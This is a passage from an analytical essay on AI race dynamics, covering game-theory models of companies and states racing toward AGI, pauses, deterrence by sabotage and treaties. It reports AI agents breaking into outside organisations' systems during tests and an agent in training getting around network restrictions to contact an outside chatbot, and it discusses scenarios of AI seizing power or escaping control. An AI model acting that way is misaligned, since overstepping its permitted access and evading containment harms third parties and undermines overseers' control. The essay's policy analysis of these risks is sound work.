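A rival's Unsafe move in one round predicted an Unsafe move by the participant in the next. When the players were level and the participant had just played Safe, her odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just played Unsafe. The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being ahead made Unsafe play less likely, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

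The researchers looked for these patterns after their hypotheses had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. The setbacks in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. And because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more risk people take when a competitor appears. It still bears on the entry example, which assumes that a careful company stays ten points more careful than its rival throughout the race. If people tend to take shortcuts when a rival does, that gap will shrink, and the careful company will move closer to the row of the table in which entry never helps.

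### Judging one's own carefulness

A company that builds AI because it believes it is more careful than its rivals has to be right about that. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this motive "benevolent preemption" and gives Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples, since each has justified building AI by saying his company has better judgement or purposes. Even if all three are sincere, they cannot all be running the most careful company.

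Tan's model, first published in December 2025, shows how the motive to deploy AGI first can stay just as strong even as the danger grows. Suppose that either of two players can deploy first, and that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying uses up 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 500. The player who deploys first can expect 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, while the player who waits and lets the other deploy can expect −100. So each would rather deploy first than let the other do it, although both would be better off at zero if neither deployed. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected results would be −930 and −1,000. The advantage of going first would still be 70, because both players lose the same amount in a disaster whoever causes it.

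If a player also believes that she is safer than her rival, the size of the disaster matters again, but it pushes her in the wrong direction, toward going first. Suppose she puts her own chance of disaster at 10% and her rival's at 20%. This belief adds 50 to the advantage of going first if a disaster would mean a loss of 500, and 500 if it would mean a loss of 5,000. The people most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided that they trust themselves more than they trust anyone else. If they are in fact no safer than the rival, hurrying will not have reduced the risk.

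All of this assumes that the rival will deploy if the first player doesn't. Tan defends this assumption for a race already under way, and contrasts his result with a model by three other researchers in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, as in Roussel and colleagues', a large enough danger can make restraint stable. Tan also suggests changing the incentives, for example by making a company liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share the gains. If the loser received half the prize, neither company would have a reason to be first.

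Overconfidence does more damage when many companies can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five groups are each considering whether to start an AI company, that doing so would in fact make the world less safe, and that each group has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 67%. With ten groups it is 89%. No group has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen, because the decision falls to whichever group makes the most optimistic mistake. (Tan uses the same name for something slightly different, the rush to deploy first among people who each trust only themselves.)

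Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and didn't. A founder who believes that her company would make AI safer should ask how many well-informed people looked at the same facts and stayed out. If most of them did, she is more likely to be wrong than they are. Someone with nothing to gain should check her answer, as with estimates of a rival's missiles.

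Anthropic's policy goes some way towards this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those other developers impose anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. But outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it or the company has heavily redacted the risk report for a highly capable model, and the reviewers' advice is not binding.

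Critics doubt that such promises last. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, contends that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later pushed the frontier without clearly acknowledging the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the 2026 revision as a question of whether the company can be trusted at all. GovAI is more forgiving in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment nobody would keep, but worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules. If they do, the revision will have added to *x*.

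### Can one company slow down?

Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow development without regulators' help.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

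Both companies kept their place at the front despite their pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, and on 7 September the two models shared the lead in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems. A company can evidently slow part of its work for a few weeks without falling behind. But the two pauses probably overlapped, so neither company had to slow down while its closest rival continued at full speed.

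OpenAI's next pause was a harder test because it came when the company was behind. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month that model led the Artificial Analysis ranking.

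These pauses count against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, and a little against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not deter companies from racing. But both companies were reacting to break-ins by their own systems, for which victims, regulators and customers could blame them. Such blame is close to the private liability that Tan recommends. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger it shares with everyone and nobody has yet seen.

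Amodei returned to the question on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Competitors respond in roughly this way in the economists' model, although a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by falling behind. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while noting that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

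Whether pausing alone makes the world safer depends on how much it reduces the careful company's chance of finishing first. In the entry example with an *x* of 3, the careful company has a 13% risk, its rival 23%, and the total is 18%. A pause to improve safety might cut the careful company's risk to 9%. If its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 45%, the total risk drops to 16.7% and the pause is worthwhile. If its chance falls to 30%, the total rises to 18.8%, and Anthropic's warning about pausing alone is correct. The pause lowers the total risk only if that chance stays above about 36%.

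On these figures, the careful company could lose more than a quarter of its chance of winning before a pause did any harm. A pause of a few weeks would rarely reduce its chance that much, but a pause of a year might. The replaceability argument is therefore a much better reason to reject an indefinite pause than to reject every pause, and a company that uses it should be able to say roughly how long it could wait before the delay did harm.

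The careful company would also have to know how its risk compares with its rival's, which no company can learn by examining only itself. Evaluators could compare Anthropic and OpenAI if both companies let the same people work inside them and publish what they found.

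## Must a state race to build the most powerful AI?

People who think the United States must race to build the most powerful AI argue that restraining American companies may only help a rival country that doesn't restrain its own. An American president could send evaluators into Anthropic and OpenAI and press both companies to slow down if the results were bad, but he couldn't do the same to a laboratory in Hangzhou.

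### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the assumptions behind this view roughly as follows.

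1. AGI, or something as powerful, is feasible soon.
2. The first state to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
3. If the rival gained that advantage, the result would be much worse for the state's own people, and perhaps for everyone.
4. The rival is racing to build it, or probably will.

The second assumption matters most. AI systems that can do AI research could build better systems, which could build better ones still, so a lead of a few months might grow into an overwhelming one. The leader might then use AI to find its rival's missile submarines, or to build a missile defence without gaps, leaving the rival unable to threaten retaliation. Nuclear-armed states have had a poor record of getting their way by threats, but carrying out those threats would have done them serious harm. A state that had nothing to fear from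 retaliation might do much better.

Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, because a dictator with obedient machines would no longer depend on soldiers and policemen who might refuse an order.

Supporters of a race can accept that the technology is dangerous. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States give up part of that lead, if necessary, to make its systems safe. Others repeat Anthropic's argument that safety research requires advanced systems, and they expect those systems to help with the research.

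Not all official documents go as far. The congressional commission's 2024 recommendation did name AGI as the goal. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls victory "imperative", but it describes a race largely to have the biggest AI industry and set the world's standards. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. So the case for building more power stations and data centres doesn't by itself justify building a system that nobody may be able to control.

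### How the payoffs change

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Their scores rank the outcomes by each state's preference, and the sizes of the gaps mean little. If neither state races, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. A state therefore scores higher by racing whether its rival races (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3), but both states would prefer neither racing to both racing. They then change the scores in three steps.

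| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Still a prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No gain from racing if the rival holds back |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

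The first change reflects five kinds of catastrophe. AI systems could seize power, or a few people could use obedient systems to seize it. A rival could start a war to stop the project. Smaller disruptions could accumulate until society collapsed, and people could hand over decisions to AI little by little until they had lost control. Making AI do what its designers intend would directly prevent only the first. Preventing the others would also take laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which need time that a race doesn't allow. A race also leaves less time for technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

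These dangers reduce the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. That is still better than the 0 for being left behind, so a state that expects its rival to race should race as well. If a mutual race scored below 0, say −1, a state that was sure its rival would race should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their scores. Anyone who agrees with the remark attributed to Compton about the Nazis should include this difference in the scores.

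The second change reflects doubts about whether the winner would dominate. If AI improves in many modest steps, a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate, rather than one, and its rival could steal the model before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable states.

The third change raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperating states could develop safety methods together and would be less likely to fight. Mutual restraint now scores higher than racing alone, which makes this a trust dilemma. A racer could accept everything up to this point and reject the 5, since it is right only if useful cooperation is available. He could also say that 3 is too low for racing alone, because a state whose rival has stopped can build slowly and carefully.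 That is a fair point about the first few months, but a rival that saw the other state still building would have little reason to stay stopped, and the careful builder would soon be racing again.

### Could winning be self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about survival, then China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished, perhaps by a cyberattack or by bombing data centres and chip factories.

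Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China can keep up and the United States loses its lead, but if they can't, China may have to choose between force and submission. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

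If the racers' assumptions are correct, a loss of control is also more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene. A sudden leap would leave researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, and could ignore courts and elections. This weakens the claim that an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one, because that claim assumes the United States would remain a democracy.

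Supporters of racing can dispute part of this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they doubt that a preventive war is likely at present, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also think a race would add to the danger of a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. So the risk of war depends on how many governments come to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence.

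A defender of racing could also make the weaker claim that advanced AI would bring a large advantage but not a decisive one. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and a sudden leap would be less likely, but losing the race would also be less terrible. A defender can't justify racing by the threat of total defeat and also call it safe because the winner's advantage would be limited.

### When would a pause serve a state's own interests?

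Roussel and colleagues use a model to show how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state. In the harshest version of the race, a safe victory by the rival is worth 0. A loss of control is worth −*C* to each state, so if *C* is 5, losing control is five times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A state that races and finishes first has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses to work on safety has none. But racing makes a state more likely to finish first.

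Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. The figures below follow from the model's formulas.

| | Chance of winning safely | Chance of a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race while the rival pauses | 69% | 12% |
| Both race | 42% | 15% |
| Pause while the rival races | 18% | 12% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory by 19 percentage points but creates a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe victory by 24 points and the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 points, because the rival usually finishes first and may cause a catastrophe itself. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between those values the states are in a trust dilemma, and each should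 pause if it expects the other to.

The results change if one state is ahead. A leader with a 90% chance of winning an even contest should pause, even alone, once *C* is above about 1, partly because it would still finish first two times in three. Its rival would race against a pausing leader until *C* reached about 3.7, so between those values the leader does best by pausing even though its rival races. Sharing the benefits would lower the thresholds for pausing. In a race between equals, they would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser kept 30% of the value of winning.

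The model assumes that a pause removes the danger completely, which favors pausing. A racer could reply that a pause of two years might leave researchers almost as ignorant as before. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, who have no experience of superintelligence. The model also has only two states, which decide once and agree about *C*, but a president who thinks the danger is invented would put *C* close to zero and race.

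Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk of losing control of AI more seriously, and point to the 2023 international declaration at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence is from 2023 and 2024. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they concede that investment and political rhetoric suggest the major powers still see more to gain than to fear from racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the RAND research institute, also finds that adding dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

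These models of self-interest are relevant to the duty to race because that duty is supposed to protect citizens. If pausing would make citizens safer, their government can't be obliged to race in order to protect them.

### Is China racing?

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies let anyone download many leading models. A state that expected AI to decide who ruled the world would presumably have invested more and restricted both the movement of researchers and the release of models. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China in 2026. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American companies and commentators "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race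 for lasting dominance.

Some evidence supports the other side. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has a programme to build it before the Americans and use it to dominate them. The state could, however, take over the company's work.

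Public statements are weak evidence of restraint, as Soviet promises about germ weapons showed. A Chinese project to build superintelligence would probably need data centres visible to satellites, but data centres for commercial chatbots would look much the same. American intelligence agencies should therefore look for signs of a change in purpose, such as companies that stop releasing their models or a sudden transfer of chips from commercial work to a state laboratory.

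The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race for survival. It has loosened its export controls several times, and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Yet in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who read only the president's statements would have good reason to recommend a race, but might be less sure after looking at the chip sales.

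### Pfaff's tests

Pfaff's argument for a duty to build starts with the risk of coercion. A rival with much better hacking tools could carry out a threat with less harm to itself than if it launched a nuclear attack, and it would not need superintelligence or a decisive advantage. But the more modest the threat, the more easily a state can counter it by repairing software and keeping backup systems instead of building a more powerful AI.

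The most extreme threat, a rival that could disarm everyone else, is also the least certain. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Rendall and colleagues reply that humans may be no better at predicting what such a system could do than gorillas would be at predicting how humans might defeat them. This unpredictability is a good reason not to feel safe, but it does not justify confidence that building one's own system would help.

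Pfaff also requires that having the technology would enable a state to resist. An AI system that escapes its owner's control can't protect anybody, and it might attack both sides. If AI systems stayed under control and the state that came second could still deter the state that came first, the United States would need to keep up, but it would have no duty to win. If coming second were useless, racing would protect Americans only if they won, and they would bear the risks of the race either way.

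Racing must also be proportionate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American race adds 5 percentage points to the chance of human extinction and reduces the chance of Chinese dominance by 30 points. If the government counts only harm to Americans, racing is proportionate if extinction would be less than six times as bad for them as Chinese dominance. Someone who expects that dominance to be cruel and permanent might judge the race proportionate, though a Brazilian would have less reason to.

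Americans might not accept the bargain. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned the poll, so other pollsters should check the figure. But if the social contract rests on terms that citizens could accept, a government that races on their behalf should at least find out whether they accept these terms.

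Pfaff wants controls that can limit harm, including harm nobody foresaw. To see whether such controls could come first, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple picture from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A developer can safely handle AI only up to some level of capability, and it stays safe if it stops whenever its most capable system is about to pass that level. Many safety tests are useful only because they show when a developer should stop, so a state that has resolved not to stop will gain little from running them.

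Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead is the best reply. A state two years ahead can stop for a year when a test goes badly and still be ahead. Rendall and colleagues question whether it would stop. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States reaching superintelligence without a Chinese attack, then persuading or forcing China to accept American safety rules. It also depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration, although the Action Plan recommends research on controlling AI. A government that relied on this argument could make it more credible by announcing in advance which test results would make it stop, and for how long.

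Finally, Pfaff would have states decide separately whether to develop a weapon and whether to field it. That protects people only if the weapon is harmless before it is fielded, but AI can do harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It would be safer to decide on each large training run separately and require developers to show beforehand that they can contain the result.

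On these tests, there is a fairly good case for a duty to build defences and monitor rivals' work on AI. The case for a duty to reach superintelligence first is much weaker, and it would fail if a less dangerous alternative were good enough.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other from building superintelligence. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". Each state would know that if it tried to build a system that could dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking data centres.

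A government that fears losing a race could instead develop the ability to damage its rival's project, which may be easier than overtaking it and doesn't require a superintelligence of its own. It would still be building something dangerous, since tools that can wreck a data centre can also wreck a hospital. But those tools carry much less risk of ending human control over the future than a superintelligence does.

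Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work in smaller data centres or spread it over many sites, leaving rivals less to attack. Better security will also make the largest projects harder to sabotage. If hacking stopped working, governments would have only missiles left, and one might strike a data centre by mistake when it was training something harmless, such as a weather model.

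Deterrence also works only if each side knows what the other will not tolerate. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but nobody has defined the training run that would justify an attack, and what counts as dangerous will change as AI improves. States that wanted to rely on sabotage would therefore need to negotiate over what would justify an attack, although the policy was supposed to make that kind of negotiation unnecessary.

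A state can also prepare without threatening anyone. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States try neither to win the race nor to slow it. They recommend that it make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive whatever happens. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the question of whether the greatest dangers lie in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. If they lie in the period before AGI, resilience is worth having even if nobody ever builds AGI. Resilience wouldn't be enough against a rival that could defeat every countermeasure, but joining the race and losing wouldn't protect a state from that rival either.

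### A legal duty to regulate

Some lawyers think states already have a duty that weighs against racing. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats from private companies. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that this obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be serious and irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action.

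Racers and regulators both say that a government must protect its people's lives. But a government that skips the measures it can take today, such as compulsory tests, can't easily say that its concern for life forces it to take the much larger risk of racing. A racer could reply that winning is itself the protective measure. However, the American government already has power over the company in California, while the danger from China depends on a forecast.

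The legal argument has limits. The committee's views carry weight but do not bind states, and governments have wide discretion over how to protect life. A state could also meet a duty to regulate while still racing, if its rules required only tests and accident reports. The United States has ratified the treaty but denies that it applies to people outside American territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Because the treaty binds only one of the two main competitors, it won't reassure critics of the other, so the legal duty can't replace an agreement between them.

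### Would either side cheat?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for an international treaty on safety "fanciful". Advocates of racing doubt such a treaty would work mainly because each side would gain by cheating and nobody could be sure of detecting the cheating. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that both worries are reasonable.

Katzke and Futerman answer the first worry by saying that in a trust dilemma a state wants to cheat only if it thinks the other side is cheating. They answer the second by arguing that inspections don't have to be perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not intend the scores in their table as real quantities, but if one treats them that way, the final row can illustrate this point. If the rival keeps the agreement with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*),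 so holding back is better when *p* is above one in three. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, where the gains from mutual restraint are larger, *p* only has to be above one in nine.

These figures assume that a state scores 0 if it keeps the agreement while its rival cheats, only one point worse than a mutual race. People who favor racing think being cheated would be a disaster. If it scored −10, a state would need to be about 85% sure of its rival before it held back. Katzke and Futerman can't easily dismiss this objection, because they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would put everyone else at its owner's mercy. But if a mutual race also scored −10, because it would probably end in war or a loss of control, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. So two governments might both want a treaty but demand very different inspections,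 because they disagree about whether being cheated or a mutual race would be worse.

How much certainty inspectors could provide depends partly on technology. Arms control often fails because the inspections that would prove compliance would also expose military secrets. It works best for technologies that look different from civilian ones and are not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman conceded in 2024 that AI in general fails both conditions, but argued that a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. Inspectors could monitor these with satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and devices built into the chips.

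That argument has weakened in one respect. The companies closest to superintelligence, if anyone is close, are training general-purpose models that they also sell to the public, so a huge data centre found by an inspector could serve either purpose. A treaty would probably have to limit the size of training runs, or require outside tests before a company exceeded a certain capability, instead of banning a separate kind of project. Negotiators would also have to revise the limits regularly, because more efficient methods would let a cheat do more with fewer chips.

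A temporary treaty can still be better than a race. If inspectors could reliably detect only projects that used at least 100,000 chips, a treaty would be useful for as long as building superintelligence required that many. Each side could keep its existing systems and its ability to resume work, much as the United States could have kept its atomic bombs while it tested whether the Soviet Union would give up developing the hydrogen bomb. The sooner a state could detect cheating, the less it would risk by holding back.

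### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have made some small agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This addresses one danger that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, that military AI could leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. The agreement would be very hard to verify, but neither side has much to gain by breaking it, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war.

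In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the talks did not mean he had accepted the case for a pause.

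The channel could be useful sooner than any limit on development. If an American system escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese network, Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. For the same reason, the two sides could begin with research on containing AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed even if other agreements fail. Americans who learned how to keep a system from escaping would usually be safer if the Chinese knew how too. Some of that knowledge could also make a rival's AI more useful to its army, so the governments would have to choose what to share. But Pfaff's test requires a state to have tried the less dangerous alternatives, and neither government would meet it if it used the channel only to report accidents and never asked what the other would accept in return for slowing down.
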